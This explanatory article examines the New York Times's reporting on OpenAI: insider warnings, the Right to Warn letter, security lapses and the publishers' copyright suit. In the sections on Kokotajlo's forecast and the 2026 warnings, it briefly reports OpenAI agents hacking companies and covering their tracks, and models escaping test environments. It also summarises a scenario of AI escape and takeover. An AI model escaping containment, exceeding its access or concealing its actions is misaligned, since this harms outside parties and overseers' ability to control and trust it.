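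The Times was the first to report the quarrel between Altman and Toner, and Murati's role in Altman's firing. Both reports have held up well, but its early emphasis on fear of the technology has not. Its first accounts also made the firing look more impulsive than it was, because they didn't show how much written material the directors had. The directors are partly to blame for this, since they said almost nothing in public while Altman's allies talked freely.

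### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 Kevin Roose published "OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance". The article centred on Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI's governance team in 2022 and left in April 2024. He told Roose that AGI might well arrive by 2027 and that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. That estimate was his own, and the open letter he had helped to organise did not include it.

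Thirteen people signed the letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind, one of them still there. Six of the OpenAI group withheld their names, including all four who still worked at the company. Geoffrey Hinton and two other prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed it. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report crimes, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

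- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish it by withholding money an employee has already earned
- to give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation
- to let current and former staff voice such concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed

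The first demand came from employees' experience at OpenAI, which had asked departing staff to sign a promise never to disparage the company. Those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of what he owned. Kelsey Piper of Vox first reported the agreements on 17 May and then published the documents. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. OpenAI dropped it and released most former staff from their promises before Roose's story appeared, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

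Kokotajlo also told Roose that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India containing GPT-4, then unreleased, without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After publication, Microsoft reversed itself and confirmed that the test had included an early version of GPT-4, as Kokotajlo had said. The November 2022 complaint about Sydney on Microsoft's support forum also fits a test that year.

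OpenAI responded to the letter in general terms, saying it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It gave much the same reply in August, when Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left within months. Like most Times stories about OpenAI, Roose's article disclosed that the paper was suing the company.

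OpenAI later published a policy on raising concerns and set up an anonymous hotline. The law has changed more slowly. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which since January 2026 has protected some employees of AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, which covers much of the second demand. The law does not protect someone who takes confidential evidence to a newspaper, so giving the Times an internal document is still a considerable risk.

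### Kokotajlo's forecast

In April 2025, Roose wrote about Kokotajlo again in an article on *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo had written with four others, including Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex. *AI 2027* describes, month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain might automate its own research. Its AI becomes better than any human programmer in March 2027 and far exceeds people at everything by the end of that year. The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which the company slows down and people keep control, and one in which AI kills nearly everyone.

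Roose gave space to doubters, including Ali Farhadi, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who told him that the forecast did not seem to have a basis in scientific evidence. This was a reasonable complaint about method. The project published its models and assumptions, but the results depended heavily on the authors' guesses about how quickly AI would speed up AI research. Kokotajlo himself thought 2028 likelier than 2027 when the scenario came out, and he later moved his estimate to around 2030.

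The scenario's most dramatic dates are still ahead, but its picture of 2026 looks much less fanciful now than it did to Farhadi. AI writes most of the code at the leading labs, as it does at OpenBrain in the scenario. Humans still played an important part in the research this autumn. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, said that researchers still had to supply ideas and supervise the models' work, though he expected a coming generation of models to think of equally good ideas themselves (不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a Chinese newsletter article). Serious misbehaviour has come sooner than the scenario predicted. OpenBrain's staff conclude in January 2027 that their model might be able to survive on its own if it escaped. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into companies and tried to cover their tracks, as NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's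 commitment to safety* (2026) recounts. The Times also appears in the scenario, publishing a leaked memo about an untrustworthy model in October 2027.

### The stolen messages

Security had worried some OpenAI employees for years. In July 2024 Metz reported that early in 2023 a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging system and taken details from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, but not the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

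OpenAI did not deny the breach, so the core of the report is solid. The headline also raised the fear that China could steal such secrets, but the evidence for that was thinner. Much of it came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher who had sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. OpenAI had fired him that spring, accusing him of leaking, and he said the firing was political. The company replied that his security concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his claims. Whatever his motives, the theft showed that his general worry was reasonable, but it was not evidence of Chinese involvement.

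### The warnings of 2026

Two years later, on 29 September 2026, the Times published a more serious security story, "OpenAI Ignored Employees' Warnings About Safely Testing A.I. Models". Two employees had raised concerns about how the company was testing its newest models. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned Of Security Gaps, Company Ignored Them* (2026), they did so months before some of those models escaped their test environments and did things nobody had told them to do.

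This is better insider evidence than a prediction, because the employees described a weakness before the escapes happened. The claim that their warnings were "ignored" needs more proof, since a manager can take a warning seriously and still fail to fix the problem in time, and the person who gave the warning may never see the attempt. Still, Kokotajlo had made a similar complaint about OpenAI as it was when he left in 2024. In an interview that 不懂经 relays, he said its leaders were very good at listening to everyone, agreeing, and then doing nothing.

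The other big story of the season began on X, where Coxon announced in early September that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in the post, which is reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). Within days it had 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). The Times headline, "The A.I. Researcher Whose Rebellion Is Changing Everything", fairly describes the effect on public argument but overstates the effect on policy. The New York Times's *Hard Fork* notes, which recommend the story, also describe the Trump administration rejecting the regulation that AI companies were requesting.

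Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, two months before they would have vested, and that he still holds equity in OpenAI. That makes it hard to dismiss him as self-interested. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, so his charge of irresponsibility is mainly about the decision to race at all. He is a good source on what people inside the labs believe and plan, but less useful on specific misconduct.

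Colleagues who stayed confirmed what he said about those beliefs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote the next day that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he thought Anthropic was doing its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for systems far beyond human ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was risky to race towards models that build their own successors. Fortune (2026) reports that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company.

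Even so, Newton gives reasons to be suspicious when AI companies warn about their own products. The companies may be marketing those products, shifting blame, or seeking rules that would suit them better than their competitors. These suspicions apply more to executives than to someone who gives up shares. Former staff have a different bias, because those who leave in protest are the ones who disagreed, so their accounts can't show how common their view was. Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", so concern about the speed of development clearly extended well beyond those who quit.

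### Where insiders now speak

The Times is no longer the default outlet for AI lab insiders. "What Would You Do If Your Employer Could Destroy the World?", the best-known collection of exit interviews, appears in *Hard Fork*'s reading list, but 不懂经 credits it to New York magazine. It features eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose reasons for leaving differed enough to make a shared script unlikely. Jeff Wu, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that OpenAI played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic justified its own speed by portraying competitors as evil. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, worried more about disruption to people's jobs.

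David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for a dozen OpenAI releases, announced his resignation in The Atlantic in October. He argued that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Ezra Klein then interviewed him for Times Opinion. Josh Marshall, the founder of the political site Talking Points Memo, had been looking for a reliable narrator on AI and thought Robinson came close (Talking Points Memo, 2026, *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*). Robinson had joined OpenAI from outside Silicon Valley, sceptical of predictions of both triumph and doom, and after three years he could no longer rule out the catastrophic risks. Marshall cautioned that anyone who works somewhere for that long absorbs some of its assumptions.

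The Opinion section has also published essays by former OpenAI employees. In October 2025 Steven Adler, who had led product safety work there, challenged the company's claim that it had reduced ChatGPT's mental health risks enough to allow erotica, and asked it to publish the data. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in a guest essay over its advertising plans. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted hers among at least four prominent departures from AI companies within about a week. These essays tell readers who is speaking and why, which an anonymous quotation can't do.

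Employees who could lose their jobs still need anonymity to speak to reporters. In November Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their companies' unreleased models were becoming too powerful to use safely, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Some researchers can voice such fears openly because the companies need them. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) relays a report that a small group of these researchers has "extraordinary influence" and regularly clashes with executives.

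That freedom may be shrinking. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. They told NPR that the company had punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues deny leaking to The Information and write that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, reporters will hear less from inside OpenAI, and more of what they hear will come from anonymous sources.

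## What is the copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft about, and where does it stand?

The New York Times Company sued OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in Manhattan on 27 December 2023. It accuses them of copying millions of its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and of offering products whose answers reproduce those articles or take their place. The companies could lose on one claim and win on the other, because training copies an article whether or not a user sees any of it.

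The two sides had been negotiating for months. The New York Times writes in its *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) that it wanted fair value for its content, as it had received from Google, Meta and Apple for earlier products. OpenAI writes in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a web page, that the talks were in good faith and that it learned of the suit by reading the paper. Four other publishers have since brought similar cases. Judge Sidney Stein is hearing all of these cases together with suits by book authors, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over evidence.

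### The copied passages

Exhibit J of the Times's complaint contains 100 examples of GPT-4 continuing Times articles almost word for word, sometimes for several paragraphs. The Times got these passages by prompting the model with the opening of an article.

OpenAI called such regurgitation "a rare bug" and accused the Times of manipulating prompts to manufacture it. In March 2026, more than two years later, OpenAI asked Wang to make the Times hand over the full record of those prompts and to let it question the consultant who had worked on the exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

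Even when given the start of an article, a model can't continue it word for word for several paragraphs unless it has memorised them. The examples are therefore good evidence that OpenAI trained on Times articles and that GPT-4 retained parts of them. They are poor evidence of what ordinary users receive, because few people would paste in the start of an article to get the rest, although the start is often what a paywall leaves visible.

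### The fight over users' chats

The publishers asked for ChatGPT's records to learn what ordinary users receive from it. On 13 May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep every chat it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI (2025) objected and quoted the Times's own editorial board, which had written that Americans "shouldn't have to sacrifice their privacy" to use digital tools. The objection was fair, since the order affected hundreds of millions of people with no connection to the case. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, except for some accounts the publishers had flagged.

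The publishers also wanted a sample of 120 million chats from ChatGPT's first two years. OpenAI offered 20 million, then resisted handing those over. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports that OpenAI argued 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI proposed searching for the relevant chats itself. The publishers answered that OpenAI would anonymise the chats first and that they would read them only in a secure environment. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. He reasoned that users had given their chats to OpenAI voluntarily, so they had a weaker privacy interest than people whose phones the government had tapped.

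Anonymising reduces the risk to users but can't remove it, because people type identifying details into their chats. Still, the publishers needed the irrelevant chats too, because nobody can work out how rare copying is without them, and OpenAI now relies on them for that purpose.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats, from before it installed a filter to block regurgitation. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she also ordered it to hand over parts of a journal kept by its president, Greg Brockman. She put off deciding whether to punish OpenAI for its conduct.

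The publishers renewed that request in a motion on 9 July. The News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of telling the court for two years that it could not readily search its training data or its chats, when it had already built tools for this, called Project Giraffe. They also accuse it of deleting billions of chats, some of them after Wang's order to keep them, and of replacing about 10% of the 20 million chats in the sample, though the two figures they give for replacements add up to nearer 9%. They want Stein to bar OpenAI from using the sample and to treat it as established that ChatGPT regurgitated their articles on a substantial scale.

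These are one side's allegations, and much of the testimony behind them is redacted. OpenAI told the court that Giraffe was an attempt to answer a different but closely related question. But Wang has also criticized OpenAI. She called the sample "unusable" when OpenAI first delivered it with 19 billion redactions, and she later found that OpenAI's witness had come poorly prepared.

### 10.8 million articles and 24 passages

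On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when no material fact is in dispute. The publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million articles, about 6 million of them from the Times, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. OpenAI replies that the publishers' own experts found only 6.3 million of these in its training data. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert searched 20 million chats and found 24 verbatim copies of passages from the articles, a rate of 0.00012%.

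The publishers say OpenAI or Microsoft copied 10.8 million articles, while the 24 are passages that the chatbot reproduced in conversations. Both numbers can be right, because OpenAI could have copied every article and still built a chatbot that almost never repeats one.

The publishers' experts found similarly low rates, so the count is probably sound. But it covers only word-for-word copying, not summaries or close paraphrases. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample also omits temporary chats, deleted chats and business accounts. At that rate, a billion chats would still contain about 1,200 copied passages. If Stein grants the July motion, OpenAI will not be able to use the figure at all.

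Both sides also tried to make the models reproduce articles. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some on versions of the models that the public can't use. OpenAI says they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles and, on average, under 4.4% of the text of each. That is little text, but there are so many articles that 2.6% of them could still be more than 250,000.

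### The four fair use factors

OpenAI's main defence is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors.

The first is the purpose of the copying. Judges favour copying that is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose or adds something new. OpenAI argues that journalists write articles to inform and engage readers, whereas it used them to teach a model the patterns of language and facts about the world. The publishers reply that the purpose is the same, because chatbots also deliver news to readers. They add that OpenAI and Microsoft did not need their articles in particular, since the companies' own experts admit that the models could have learned to generalise without them (PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026)).

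OpenAI has the stronger side of this argument on training, since a model that writes code and translates letters is plainly different from a newspaper. Its case is weaker on ChatGPT's web browsing, which fetches current articles to answer questions about the news. OpenAI argues that browsing extracts facts, which nobody owns, and that more than 96% of the disputed copies were only short snippets from Microsoft's search engine. It also argues that publishers gave implied permission by not blocking its browsing software. The Times blocked it only in April 2024, about a year after OpenAI had explained how. The publishers answer that copyright does not require owners to opt out.

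The second factor is the nature of the work. The law protects factual writing less than fiction, and OpenAI points to items such as sports results from 1941. That example favors OpenAI, because an investigation or a review contains far more original expression. The third factor is how much the defendant copied. OpenAI copied whole articles but stresses how little of them users see. The Second Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind Stein, accepted similar reasoning in 2015, when it let Google scan entire books and show short snippets.

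The fourth fair use factor, harm to the market for the original, is likely to decide the case. OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, compared individual users' habits and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the publishers' sites. OpenAI also says that the Times has record numbers of subscribers and that two-thirds of the Times articles in the case date from before 1981. It says the publishers criticise Goldfarb's study but have produced no comparable one.

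Growth alone proves little, because the Times might have grown faster without ChatGPT. Kint (2026), in *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it*, makes a similar objection and adds that the defendants must prove the absence of harm. He runs a trade body for publishers, so he is not neutral, but the burden does fall on whoever claims fair use. The publishers also have internal messages from OpenAI. The head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, wrote that AI products were "largely substitutive" and posed an "existential threat" to publishers, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*.

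Turley's words help the Times only if the substitution he meant counts under copyright law. If people stop visiting a news site because ChatGPT gives them the facts, the site loses money, but copyright does not protect facts. The Second Circuit held in the Google case that sales lost this way generally don't count. The publishers therefore also rely on "market dilution", the theory that large amounts of machine-written text can harm the market for human work even when the text copies none of that work. They calculate that generating a million news-style articles through OpenAI's service would cost about $6,800.

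### The Justice Department and the California rulings

The Trump administration backed OpenAI in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), dated 1 September. The department argues that judges must assess training separately from outputs, and that training by itself doesn't replace any work because it shows nothing to the public. To reject the theory of market dilution, it cites Joan Didion, who typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked. It says the theory would have meant she owed Hemingway money for everything she published. It also warns that licence fees would favour the richest AI companies and give foreign rivals an advantage.

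The legal argument for separating the two stages is serious, but the Didion comparison doesn't address the publishers' main point about scale. One writer who learns from Hemingway can't flood the market for fiction. The arguments about national competitiveness concern policy, and Stein does not have to follow the department on law or policy.

OpenAI also relies on two California rulings from June 2025, in which judges found that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use. The Times argues that those cases differ because the authors who sued had not shown that AI outputs competed with their work, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*. The Times also argues that Stein should follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, since trial judges' rulings do not bind one another.

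The Meta ruling helps both sides. Judge Vince Chhabria found for Meta because the authors had presented so little evidence of harm, but he also set out the theory of market dilution and suggested that news might be especially vulnerable to it. The Times has presented far more evidence than those authors did, though much of it is about lost visits rather than dilution.

### Where the case stands

Besides copyright infringement, the publishers' original claims covered trademarks, unfair competition and the removal of copyright notices (Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025)). In April 2025 Stein dismissed some of these but allowed the main copyright claims to proceed. He dismissed more claims on 6 August 2026, which OpenAI presents as a sign that the suit does not hold up. The core claims survived, and the Times filed its latest complaint two weeks later.

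In October the publishers withdrew a study after OpenAI showed that the publishers' lawyers had paid for it without disclosing this. Both sides replied to each other's motions on 23 October. OpenAI denied bypassing paywalls or fine-tuning GPT-3 on an archive of 1.8 million Times articles licensed only for non-commercial research (PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026)). The second denial covers only GPT-3 and only fine-tuning, which is one stage of training.

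On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Hollywood unions and ProPublica among the publishers' supporters, and library associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation among OpenAI's. By early December Stein had not ruled on fair use. If he sends all or part of the case to a jury, the trial could take place in 2027.

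The potential damages depend heavily on whether the law counts each article as a separate work or each day's newspaper as one. The usual minimum award is $750 per work, which would be about $4.5 billion for 6 million articles. The Times has printed about 35,000 daily issues over the same years, so counting by issue would lower the minimum to about $26 million. OpenAI also disputes whether the publishers own and properly registered millions of the articles.

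### The Times as investigator, seller and user

In April 2024, little more than three months after the Times sued, Cade Metz and four colleagues in its newsroom published an investigation into the practice at issue in the suit. They reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos for training, although some employees thought this might break YouTube's rules. They also reported that Google had transcribed YouTube videos for its own models, and that Meta's managers had discussed using copyrighted books even if it meant being sued. Court records released in the authors' case against Meta later showed that Meta had downloaded pirated books. The investigation suited the Times's legal argument, but two of its three main subjects were Google and Meta, which the Times had not sued.

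While its suit against OpenAI was pending, the Times licensed its articles, recipes and sports coverage to Amazon in May 2025. Amazon may use them to train its models and show excerpts through its Alexa assistant, for what The Wall Street Journal reported was $20 million to $25 million a year. The deal supports the argument that unpaid training costs publishers licence fees, but both California judges rejected that argument as circular, because AI companies owe a fee only if the law already requires one. In December 2025 the Times also sued Perplexity, an AI search company, accusing it of copying articles and attributing invented material to the paper.

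The Times also uses OpenAI's models, through an internal tool called ChatExplorer and in its advertising work. OpenAI and Microsoft sought more than 80,000 records from ChatExplorer to show that the models have legitimate uses (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Push for Records on Times' Use of ChatGPT Tool* (2025)). OpenAI accuses the Times of deleting evidence of this use. The newsroom lets its journalists use AI for tasks such as summarising articles and suggesting headlines, but not for drafting articles. The Times can use the models without hypocrisy while objecting to how OpenAI built them, but its use makes it hard to portray them as mainly a tool for copying news.

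### Does the suit colour the coverage?

OpenAI accuses the Times of turning its news coverage into "a platform for its legal arguments". Its first complaint is that reporters mention the suit too prominently, in the middle of stories. Practice does vary, and Axios, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI, puts its disclosure at the end. In one of OpenAI's examples, from December 2025, the Times clumsily interrupts the company's account of its privacy safeguards to mention a copyright claim. But a newspaper should disclose a conflict of interest where readers will see it. The wording has also become fairer. OpenAI's example from August 2024 mentions only the accusation, while those from late 2025 add that OpenAI denies it.

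The second complaint, that the Times barely covered the California rulings, would matter more if true, because readers can't see what a newspaper leaves out. OpenAI supports it with links to five outlets that reported the rulings fully, but does not count the Times's own stories or compare them with that coverage. Two of the five, The Wall Street Journal and The Guardian, belong to companies that have deals with OpenAI.

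Those deals allow a rough test of the charge, because if the suit explained the Times's critical stories, publications paid by OpenAI should be noticeably gentler. Yet The New Yorker published its long investigation of Sam Altman while its owner, Condé Nast, was an OpenAI partner. The Times's most damaging reports on OpenAI's board and staff have also mostly withstood scrutiny, and many critics accuse the paper of promoting AI rather than attacking it.

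The conflict of interest is most direct when the Times reports on the case itself. Its story on the July motion, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026), opens by attributing the claim of withheld evidence to the publishers' court filing. That attribution is proper, but it doesn't show whether the Times gives equal attention to rulings against it.
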